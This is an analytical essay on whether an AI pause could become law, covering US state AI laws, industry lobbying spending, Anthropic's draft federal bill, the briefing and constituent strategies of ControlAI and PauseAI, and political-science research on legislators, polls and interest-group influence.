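Wiener tried again with SB 53. Newsom convened a group of experts, including Li, to advise him on AI, and signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers among their employees. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million. The bill left out the earlier rules on liability and on switching models off.

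Something similar happened in New York, where the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The agreed changes removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

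Both laws are binding, and both have so far survived attempts in Congress and by Trump to override state AI rules. They are useful because the public cannot object to safety incidents it doesn't know about. But in both states the governor accepted disclosure requirements and rejected the provisions that might have stopped or seriously punished a developer. A pause would consist almost entirely of provisions like the ones the governors rejected.

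### Who lobbies, and how much they spend

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). At that rate they spend in about a week what PauseAI spent in its first three years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). These companies could easily afford more. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each.

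Those sums cover everything the companies lobby about, including taxes and exports. For AI alone, Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 per cent from a year earlier. The two sources probably use different methods, since that increase implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, more than the record reported for the last quarter of that year.

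In *Generative Influence*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O’Grady (2026) used federal disclosures to count 3,570 lobbyists who had worked on AI at least once in 2025. That was 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 per cent in 2022. Because many lobbyists have several clients, Tanglis and O’Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of these pairings, and unions, universities and advocacy groups for the rest.

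The count includes any lobbyist who mentioned AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles even once, perhaps for a hospital or a bank, but misses those who described the same work in other words. Most of these lobbyists have probably never discussed a pause, but if Congress seriously considered one, the companies would already have the staff and contacts to oppose it.

The digital industry's declared spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* estimates that there are 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023. LobbyControl's 2026 total of €73 million covers only the 23 technology companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each. By that measure,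 spending has risen by 58 per cent since 2020. All these figures cover digital policy as a whole, and the companies report them themselves.

AI companies do not all lobby for the same policies. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in Washington in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Anthropic has been more willing than OpenAI to support regulation.

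### Anthropic's draft bill

A rich company that wants regulation could be a valuable ally for insiders. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to pace AI development. On 16 October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately among legislators, and many safety advocates were appalled.

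Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). According to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

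The bill would require outside evaluators to assess each company's models, but the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The bill would also override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, and would prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not set its own standard for a safe model, so any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress.

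Hashim thinks the draft is worse overall than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July and which would require licensed evaluators. But he says the draft has better provisions on companies' security, on models that escape containment, and on AI that automates AI research. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 1047, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Mowshowitz thought Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. The company had some reason to worry, because it was already in a dispute with the Trump administration.

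A spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). But within three days of the leak, Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. A few specialists had won a concession from one of the world's most valuable companies without organising a march. This supports the case for insider work, though the concession was small because it was only a promise to revise a draft.

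The draft also suggests the limits of an alliance with Anthropic. The draft's blocking power would apply to release and use, while a pause would have to stop training. A requirement to prove imminent harm makes most sense for a model with known dangers, such as one that can help someone build a weapon, and would be very hard to meet for a system whose dangers nobody yet understands.

### Governments as interested parties

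Governments would have their own reasons to continue AI development even without lobbyists. The ministries that expect to gain from AI are a concentrated interest, much like AI companies, and they have better access to decision-makers.

Rivalry with China is the most familiar of these reasons. American politicians who favour rapid AI development ask their opponents whether they want China to win, and da Rui and Fournes argue that this talk gives China a reason to race too. They cite reports that Beijing is preparing to spend $295 billion on a network of data centres. Officials in each country can use the other's spending to justify their own, whatever either government intends. A defence minister would be blamed personally if their country fell behind, but responsibility for a global catastrophe would be spread so widely that perhaps no one would feel accountable.

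Governments also want the investment. Newsom had 32 leading companies in his state to consider, and France and Germany had Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Some governments also pressure others on behalf of their own companies. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta lobbyist, said the company would seek Trump's help whenever it felt EU rules discriminated against it. According to LobbyControl, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen postponed a €1 billion fine against Google in March 2026, reportedly to avoid American retaliation.

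Military use may be even harder to overcome. Da Rui and Fournes warn that once a country's defence and infrastructure depend on AI, its government will find it extremely difficult to act against the suppliers. Governments and suppliers can still clash, but when the US Department of War fell out with Anthropic over the limits the company wanted on military use, the government wanted fewer restrictions.

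These interests are an obstacle to both strategies. An insider who briefs a legislator about extinction competes with defence officials who have daily access and classified information. A mass movement can threaten to vote legislators out, but generals and civil servants do not stand for election, and many voters also want to stay ahead of China. But a government's interests could also favour a pause. A security service that thought a model might escape human control would have a strong reason to restrict it, whatever the public thought.

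### ControlAI's direct plan

Most legislators do not run a defence ministry or have an AI company in their district, and many have never heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction. ControlAI built its strategy, the "Direct Institutional Plan", around these legislators. Gabriel Alfour, who originated the plan, describes it in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (Alfour, 2026). Staff send politicians cold emails, then brief them in person and openly discuss the risk of extinction.

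Alfour divides the work into attention, information, persuasion and action. ControlAI more or less skips persuasion. He calls it "literally the easiest step" because people who learn they might die already care about the problem. He thinks politicians mainly lack information, and he blames other insiders for this. Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction or binding rules, and some had advised it to discuss current problems instead. He thinks this caution left the public and politicians uninformed for about ten years while the companies got a head start.

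The results suggest that those experts were too timid. In just over a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. Alfour credits the campaign with two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one about extinction risk and one about a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

The value of this support is less clear. A reader who replied to the post counted about 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the signatories. The others sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The reader looked up five of the MPs and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken publicly about superintelligence. PauseAI's British volunteers have also collected signatures from 60 policymakers for an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, so a signature on an AI statement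 may not be very difficult to get. Still, ControlAI's total impressed the head of CeSIA, a French organisation that does similar work.

Another reader suggested that information may be enough to get a politician to sign a vague statement, but not to pass a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. Alfour replied that he wants a sequence of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. His answer is sensible and gives outsiders a way to judge the plan.

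### Information or incentives

Da Rui and Fournes, who put more weight on incentives, expect briefings like these to stop working around when action becomes politically risky. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who believes everything ControlAI tells her. To act on it, she would have to oppose an industry that her own government is courting, and none of her constituents has written to her about the issue. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares her risk in speaking out before her colleagues to a fund manager's risk of losing money when the rest of the market does not.

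The 112 signatures fit both diagnoses, because a politician who had lacked only information would sign, and so would one who agreed but had no incentive to do more. The signatories' next steps should be more informative. If Alfour is right, many will sponsor a bill or vote against their party leaders once someone shows them how that would help. If PauseAI is right, most will drop out at the first step that antagonizes someone powerful. ControlAI says it is now moving on to action, so it should soon have some evidence.

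Members of the House of Lords never face an election, which makes them a rough comparison for MPs. If electoral risk holds politicians back, briefed peers should go further than briefed MPs. The two Lords debates fit this prediction, but only weakly. Peers also have more time for unusual subjects, and a debate there doesn't commit anyone to anything.

An experiment would be better. ControlAI could invite a random half of a legislature to briefings and compare what the two halves did over the following year. PauseAI could arrange for constituents to write to an independently chosen random half of the same legislators. Among legislators who received no letters, the briefings should make a large difference if the main obstacle is information, and little difference if it is incentives.

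The House of Commons is probably too small to test whether briefings work. Suppose a quarter of the 325 invited MPs accepted, and a briefing raised an MP's chance of taking some politically risky step from 5 to 15 per cent. About 24 of the invited MPs would then take that step, compared with 16 of the others, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, enough to detect the same effect.

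SB 1047 doesn't fit either side's account well. Newsom vetoed the bill after months of detailed argument, so he did not lack information, and legislators did not need pressure from a mass movement to pass it. He may also have believed that the bill was a mistake. In that case he needed persuading, a step that ControlAI skips and PauseAI assumes has already happened. He signed SB 53 a year later, but that bill was much weaker, so his signature does not settle why he vetoed SB 1047.

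For now, Alfour's diagnosis seems more convincing for ordinary legislators who have never had a briefing, while PauseAI's seems more convincing for governors, ministers and party leaders, whom the industry reached long ago. Both groups would have to agree to a pause.

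## How an organised constituency changes a legislator's choice

For constituents' private opinions to change a legislator's vote, five things have to happen:

1. Opinion: many of them favour a pause.
2. Salience: some of them care enough to choose a candidate partly because of it.
3. Organisation: somebody keeps these people in touch and tells them what she has done.
4. Visibility: she finds out that they exist.
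5. Expected electoral cost: she concludes that opposing them would lose her more votes than siding with them.

Suppose a member of Congress won her seat by 156,000 votes to 144,000, and 60 per cent of her voters, or 93,600 people, favour a pause. She would lose the seat if just over 6,000 of her voters switched to her opponent. If 1 per cent of the pause supporters would switch over the issue, she loses 936 votes and can ignore them. If 7 per cent would, she loses 6,552 votes and her seat. If support rose to 80 per cent but still only 1 per cent of supporters would switch, she would lose just 1,248 votes. A campaign that already has a majority therefore gains more by making its supporters care enough to switch than by finding more people who mildly agree. The example leaves out voters who would punish her for supporting a pause, and the money that AI companies might spend against her.

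PauseAI's main evidence for this account is one anecdote, in which Saskia Bricmont asked for more public support, and PauseAI is raising money to build that support. Such a request is also a polite way to turn campaigners down. Bricmont is a Belgian Green, and Belgian members of the European Parliament run on party lists, so her seat depends heavily on her party and her place on its list. Da Rui and Fournes also repeat their imagined briefing, this time after six months of messages from constituents. In this plausible but invented version, the expert's argument is no better, but the politician can now defend acting on it to her colleagues.

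Even people who are strongly concerned about an issue need someone to organise them. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020), a review by the head of an American education campaign, describes an experiment in which researchers emailed about 100,000 people on behalf of a climate group. Adding a paragraph about the threat to food supplies or to the reader's health moved opinion towards the group's position but reduced the number of people who signed its petition by 13 to 15 per cent. In another experiment, a health care group telephoned its members about an event. Of those who heard a standard message, 1.4 per cent came, compared with 11 per cent of those whose caller mentioned their past involvement and asked for their advice. A campaign could therefore persuade people about AI risk and still have few active supporters to show a legislator.

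### What a politician can see

Charles Tilly, a sociologist who studied the history of protest, argued that movements impress the authorities by displaying four qualities. Worthiness means that supporters seem respectable and serious, as when clergy or parents with children join a march. Unity means that they make the same demand, often with the same banners and slogans. Numbers can be marchers, members or signatures. Commitment is a willingness to accept hardship or risk, such as standing in the rain or facing arrest. In some of his work Tilly multiplied the four together, so a movement that completely lacked one quality would have no strength.

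Da Rui and Fournes apply this to letters from constituents. They do not mind if many letters are clumsy, because expert briefers can make the argument. The letters only have to show that many voters want the same thing and will remember it at the next election. Experienced volunteers who meet politicians in person can show worthiness.

However, it is hard for a movement to show a legislator both large numbers and strong commitment. PauseAI offers tools that let a supporter contact a politician in about a minute, which produces more messages but makes each one weaker evidence that the sender cares. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* points out that 10,000 emails now cost about as much to produce as 100, and that duplicate messages have forced legislators' staff to find new ways to process them. Twenty constituents who give up an afternoon to meet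 their representative may well impress her more than 2,000 identical emails.

In a 2011 survey, congressional staff rated visits from constituents above personal letters, personal letters above lobbyists, and lobbyists above form letters. *Writing Your Representatives*, a blog post that reviews research on such messages, questions this ranking because staff have an obvious reason to say that constituents come first. An experiment described by Magee supports that doubt. An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and randomly described the attendees as either local constituents or local donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times more often for the donors. A pause movement with many members and little money would probably start at a disadvantage.

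### Quiet and noisy politics

Business usually does best on issues that the public ignores. In "Business Power and Democratic Politics" (2010), the last chapter of *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." He studied the rules on hostile company takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. These rules affect jobs and the control of large firms, but few voters follow them, so parties and legislatures mostly leave them alone. Governments then rely on business for expertise and leave decisions to committees that include managers.

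If he is right, expert briefings take place where the industry is strongest. A safety researcher and a company lobbyist both offer a busy official technical advice, but the lobbyist has more colleagues, and the company may be planning to build a data centre in the official's region. A mass constituency would move the decision to a setting where expertise and access matter less. However, the industry's weakness may come first, since an issue often attracts public attention after a scandal or disaster has already damaged the industry. Campaigners who attract attention without such an event may get less from it.

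Culpepper later stressed that public attention to an issue does not guarantee that business will lose. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), he describes a Swiss vote on an inheritance tax, in which business associations united in opposition, argued that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms, and helped turn public opinion against it. But Swiss business lost other popular votes, on immigration and executive pay. He also notes that the public can attend to only a few issues at once, so AI has to displace another issue.

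Public attention may help most by dividing an industry. Once it was clear after the financial crisis that the British government would impose structural reforms on the large banks, the banks each concentrated on their own problems and stopped defending their common interests. AI companies already disagree about regulation. If they came to see some kind of pause as inevitable, each might argue for a threshold that hurt its rivals more. That would weaken their opposition but could also produce a badly designed pause.

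### Opinions that someone could stir up later

Legislators sometimes serve people who are paying no attention. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold explained this by legislators' concern for re-election. A member of Congress first asks which option would help her more at the next election, and turns to other considerations only if she sees no difference. She thinks about voters who already follow the issue and also about those who do not. She has to guess what the inattentive voters would want if they heard about it, how strongly they would feel, and how likely someone is to tell them. Even if nobody notices a vote today, an opponent could use it in an advertisement in two years.

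Arnold thought voters could hold a legislator responsible for a result only if they could trace it back to her, which meant seeing the effect, connecting it to something the government did, and knowing how their own representative voted. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* found in two survey experiments that political elites respond to traceability.

A pause does badly on this test because its costs would be easy to trace. Voters could see a closed laboratory or a falling share price and find out who had voted for the law. They could trace harm to a vote against a pause only after an accident, and perhaps not even then if nobody agreed on the cause. When a bill dies in committee, most members never have to take a position on it, so an organised constituency can help by demanding recorded votes and publicising them.

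But Arnold's theory also weakens the case for a *mass* movement. The legislator responds to the prospect that someone will tell her voters about her choice, and a newspaper, a rival candidate or a rich donor with an advertising budget could do that. A small group that could credibly promise a million dollars of advertisements might worry her as much as thousands of members would. Members, however, can also vote and persuade their neighbours, and they can keep doing both after the donor has lost interest.

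There is also evidence that the fear of losing elections matters less than Arnold and PauseAI assume. Matsusaka (2025) compared legislators' votes on laws that went to referendums in ten American states with their constituents' votes on the same laws, which are a better measure of local opinion than polls. Across 4,192 votes on 33 laws, legislators voted with the majority in their district 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Their own ideology explained their votes better than local opinion did, and the study found no reliable link between how often they agreed with their district and competitive elections, media attention or term limits.

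Matsusaka concludes that voters get their way mainly by electing people who already think as they do. If so, a pause movement would do better to recruit sympathetic candidates and help them win their primaries than to threaten incumbents. It would still need voters, but earlier, and in places where a seat was open or an incumbent was weak. However, Matsusaka studied laws that went to referendum, which are unusually contentious, so legislators may have had firmer views on them than they have on AI.

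### Experiments with real legislators

On subjects other than AI, political scientists have tested expert briefings and messages from constituents separately, with real votes at stake.

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran the first of the message experiments, published in 2009, with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition's supporters emailed only one group. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, the emails raised support by 20 percentage points, although each legislator received only about three. The true effect could easily have been much smaller or larger. If the groups were equal in size and about half of the legislators without emails voted for the policy, the margin of error would be about 17 points.

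The second experiment took place in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a law requiring schools to have an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Richard Cole randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive either no calls from constituents or a target of 22, 33 or 65 (Bergan 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*). A consulting firm telephoned constituents, described the bill, and connected those who were willing to their legislator's office. Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none.

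Larger numbers of calls had no additional effect, and Bergan found no difference between competitive and safe districts. These results are some evidence against the idea that calls work by making legislators afraid of losing, since 65 angry voters should frighten a legislator more than 22, especially one with a small majority. The study was too small to rule out moderate differences, but the results fit a simpler explanation, in which a legislator with no strong view on a minor bill learns from a few calls which way her constituents lean.

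Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested that explanation more directly. They surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in 2008, then gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted, even though no one had contacted or threatened them on the public's behalf. After finding a coding error, Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, withdrew the conclusion of an earlier reanalysis that the true effect was nearly twice as large because the information had spread to other legislators.

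Legislators do not usually seek out information about their constituents' opinions. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 American legislators to use an online dashboard of this information. Only 11 per cent opened it in one experiment and 2.3 per cent in another, and those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought. A dashboard covering many issues is easier to ignore than a result about next week's vote, so the two findings are compatible. A pause campaign would probably find it much more useful to give a legislator local results just before she has to decide than to publish a national poll.

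Expert briefings did worse. For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists, including a citizen advocate and the president of a trade association, in two state legislatures. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators policy expertise about real bills. In four experiments, the researchers found no effect on whether legislators co-sponsored the bills or supported them on social media.

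This partly supports PauseAI's emphasis on constituents. The lobbyists met legislators once or twice about bills already moving through the legislature, whereas ControlAI often introduces politicians to a danger they have never heard of. The successful experiments mostly gave legislators information about their voters, and they do not show that legislators will defy a powerful industry because they fear those voters.

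### From a school bill to a pause

Bergan warned that calls would probably have less effect on better-publicised, more polarising issues. Anti-bullying policy was new enough in Michigan that the parties had no settled positions. Many legislators will already have heard from their leaders, their donors and the White House about a pause, so they will learn less from a few calls. An industry that opposes the bill can also pay a firm to find constituents who agree with it and connect them to the same offices.

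Larger districts also require more messages. *Writing Your Representatives* notes that a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails amounted to one for every thousand constituents. The same proportion in a US House district of about 760,000 people would be 760 emails, arriving among perhaps 3,000 other messages that week.

The post estimates that changing the outcome of one vote in Congress would take about 2.2 million messages (with a range from 810,000 to 17 million), or roughly 4,000 for each of the 535 members. PauseAI's few thousand supporters could not send that many without writing constantly, but a large trade union or church could. The estimate is scaled up from an ordinary state vote, so it is probably too low for a vote on a pause.

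If the Michigan effect did carry over, 12 percentage points in the Senate would mean 12 votes, enough to take a bill from 48 supporters to the 60 it needs to end debate. But the Michigan legislators had to decide only once, on a bill that would cost schools very little. Legislators who voted for a pause would have to keep defending it while companies lost money, other countries threatened to continue development and lobbyists pushed each year to repeal it. No experiment has tested whether constituents' messages can keep politicians supporting a policy for that long.

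### Polls on a pause

Of the five links, favourable opinion has the most evidence. On 10 September 2026, a week after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported majority support for the bill's pause and its ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams is a progressive outlet sympathetic to the sponsors. Sanders and Casar had not yet introduced the bill, so respondents could not have been judging its final text. On 16 September, the outlet's *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported widespread fear of AI itself.

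But *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on the same day that only half of the voters in another poll thought AI was moving too fast. If this poll and the one on the bill are both accurate, at least 18 per cent of voters would halt frontier AI without saying that it is moving too fast. Some may have answered "not sure" about speed, or may want a ban on superintelligence whatever the pace. Others probably just agreed to a proposal that sounded cautious, and legislators have little reason to fear them.

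An earlier poll comes from a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, but its wording is fairly clear. In autumn 2025, the institute asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI, and 64 per cent thought either that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable or that nobody should ever develop it. Both groups would have reason to support a pause now. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation.

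Two polls from April 2023 show how much the wording can matter. YouGov told more than 20,000 American adults that over 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they supported such a pause. 69 per cent did. Less than two weeks later, Rethink Priorities put a more neutral question to about 2,400 adults, and 51 per cent supported a pause while 25 per cent opposed it. Differences between the samples may explain some of the 18-point gap, but YouGov's question also gave people impressive supporters and a frightening reason for a pause, without mentioning any opponents or counterarguments.

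Neither question asked respondents to weigh a pause against its possible drawbacks, such as a delayed medical treatment, a fall in their pension fund or the chance that China would continue. The rival polls on California's SB 1047 suggest that support falls when people hear about drawbacks. When the California Chamber of Commerce told respondents that the bill could mean huge fines for small start-ups and drive jobs out of the state, well under half supported it, compared with 77 per cent in the sponsor's poll. In a real campaign, voters would hear much the same from the industry's advertisements. A fair question would include both the drawbacks of a pause and the risks of going without one.

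Stating a policy's cost does not always reduce support for it. In 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 Americans whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible. Eighty per cent chose the rules. But for many people slower AI is hardly a cost, and rules about data security are much milder than a halt.

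Support for a policy is also a poor guide to how much voters care about it. Each month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list. In 2025 hardly anyone named AI or technology, while large numbers named the economy, immigration and the government. AI has been in the news far more in 2026, so its rank has probably risen. But a problem can matter to voters without deciding their vote, especially if both candidates say they are worried about it. Exit polls, such as the one at the 2026 midterm elections, are more useful to a legislator because the respondents have just voted. She would learn most from polling her own supporters on whether they would switch to a named rival who backed a pause.

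## What research finds about movements and policy

A few calls or emails can change a legislator's vote on a minor bill, but a pause movement would have to keep up pressure nationwide for years to win a law that a powerful industry opposes. Nobody can run an experiment on that scale, so researchers compare existing policies, places and movements, which makes it hard to tell what a movement caused.

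### Why movements are hard to judge

Suppose an AI system causes a deadly accident, a million people march for a pause, and Congress passes one. The march may have produced the law, or the accident may have produced both. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) point out in *Do Political Protests Matter?* that political preferences researchers cannot observe probably affect both the size of a protest and the policy that follows. Researchers who simply compared protest sizes with policies would therefore attribute the effects of those preferences to the protests.

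Policy can also affect the movement. Activists and donors like to join campaigns that look winnable, so a movement may grow because its law is already likely to pass. That would make the movement look more effective than it is. But people also protest hard when they are losing badly, which makes protest look less effective than it is. Nobody knows in general which bias is larger.

Researchers also study famous victories far more than forgotten defeats. Members of the American civil rights movement organised, protested and persisted, but so did members of many movements that failed. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) makes a similar complaint about research on lobbying. Journalists write about scandals and political scientists study bills that come to a vote, but most issues that lobbyists work on never reach a vote.

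The better studies avoid some of these biases by starting from a large set of policies chosen without regard to who won, or by using chance events, such as bad weather, that made some protests larger than others.

### Whose preferences become policy

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known study of the first kind in 2014. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, whom they called affluent. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the change happened within four years.

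The views of average citizens predicted policy quite well when considered alone. But when Gilens and Page put average citizens, the affluent and interest groups into one statistical model, the coefficient for average citizens was only 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. With the other two held constant, a proposal had about a 30 per cent chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens supported it. When support among the affluent rose from 20 to 80 per cent, the chance rose from 18 to 45 per cent.

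If this is right, the majorities who tell pollsters they want a pause should expect little from their opinion alone, but organising them might still help. Gilens and Page also found that mass-based groups, such as trade unions and AARP, had a positive influence on policy, although business groups had nearly twice as much. Bashir (2015) points out that business groups had this advantage because the study counted more of them. When Gilens and Page adjusted for the number of groups, the two kinds had roughly equal influence. The study therefore contains some evidence that ordinary people do better when they have an organisation, even though it is the study most often cited to show that they are powerless.

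The finding about average citizens is weaker than its fame suggests, because the two income groups have very similar preferences. Their support for the 1,779 proposals correlates at 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Gilens and Page attributed part of this to survey error and reduced the figure to 0.78, but even at that level it is hard to tell which group politicians are following. Bashir tested the method on simulated data in which average citizens had about half as much influence as the affluent. In more than a fifth of the trials, the method estimated that they had essentially none. Gilens disputed the simulation in a published reply. The full model also explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, so it leaves out most of what determines them.

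In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same data but looked only at who got their way. Majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on 89.6 per cent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent won 53 per cent of the time, or one more win than the middle every two years.

These win rates are a poor measure of influence, because each side would also win about half the time if Congress ignored everyone and tossed a coin. A better measure is how often a change happened when each group wanted it. The table combines counts from Branham and colleagues with figures from Bashir, and the last row is calculated from the other rows and the total number of changes.

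| Majority in favour | Questions | Adopted within four years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 616 | 23% |
| Middle only | 78 | 26% |
| Affluent only | 107 | 37% |
| Both groups | 978 | about 39% |

Support from the middle adds only two or three percentage points in either comparison, while support from the affluent adds about 14. These results are closer to the original conclusion than the critics' win rates suggest. But the two middle rows are based on fewer than 200 questions, and the proposals the groups disagreed about may have differed in other ways.

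### The newest challenge to Gilens and Page

The most thorough criticism so far is *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, which the political scientist Peter Enns published in May 2026. It examines Gilens's earlier work, which had reached the same conclusion by a different method. Gilens had looked only at proposals on which support from richer and poorer people differed by more than 10 points. Enns shows that this restriction can hide real influence, even though it seems sensible to exclude proposals that cannot show whom politicians prefer. The cause is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists within each of two groups vanishes when the groups are combined.

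An invented example shows how. The figures are the chances that a proposal passes.

| Support among poorer people | Proposals the affluent like more | Proposals poorer people like more | Both kinds combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | none | 35% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| 70% | none | 35% | 35% |

Within each kind of proposal, 20 points more support among poorer people raises the chance of passage by 10 points. In the combined column their support seems to make no difference, because the proposals they like most tend to be ones the affluent like less, and those pass less often for some other reason. Enns found this pattern in Gilens's real data. He had already argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent.

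Enns thinks the data cannot separate the influence of different income groups, so he analysed the public as a whole. In his model, moving from the lowest to the highest level of public support multiplied a policy's odds of adoption by about 22, compared with about 11 for support from business groups and 3 for support from mass-based groups. The estimates for the public and business groups are not statistically different from each other, and Enns says he cannot know whether the model is correct. The public also includes affluent people, so politicians might still be listening mainly to them.

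The statistician Andrew Gelman questioned Enns about this in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026). Gelman accepted the methodological point but doubted that it changed the political conclusion much, because proposals still pass more often when the affluent prefer them. Enns answered that politicians could hardly be tracking how support differed between income groups, so something else must explain the pattern, perhaps organised interests or the very rich. He also stressed the difference between little influence and none, since more participation would be pointless if politicians completely ignored the public, as many readers of Gilens and Page concluded they do.

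Gelman is right that political influence is probably very unequal. But Enns's distinction matters more for a mass movement, because a movement can build on a small influence. Neither side's data cover the founders and investors of AI companies, the people pause campaigners would most like to know about. An affluent household in this research earned only about $155,000 a year in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together.

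Income may also matter less than party. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, compared 49 Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 with the opinions of senators' constituents and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent. When senators had to take sides, they tended to follow their own party's voters. A pause movement with supporters in only one party could therefore have majority support nationally and still fall well short of 60 senators.

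### Ninety-eight lobbying campaigns

Gilens and Page chose policies that pollsters had asked about. Baumgartner and colleagues also wanted to study ordinary issues, including those that few people outside Washington had heard of. They picked lobbying organisations at random from official disclosure reports, giving more active organisations a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist from each which issue he or she had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and then followed each issue for four years.

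Money made little difference. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52 per cent of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47 per cent. According to a synopsis of the book, resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. The industry's millions therefore do not guarantee that it would defeat a pause.

The same result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to win through size. The side with more members won 53 per cent of the time, which is not reliably different from half. But membership is a crude measure, because it includes people who joined for other reasons, such as those who joined AARP for the insurance. A smaller group whose members all cared about the issue might have done better, but Baumgartner and colleagues did not measure that.

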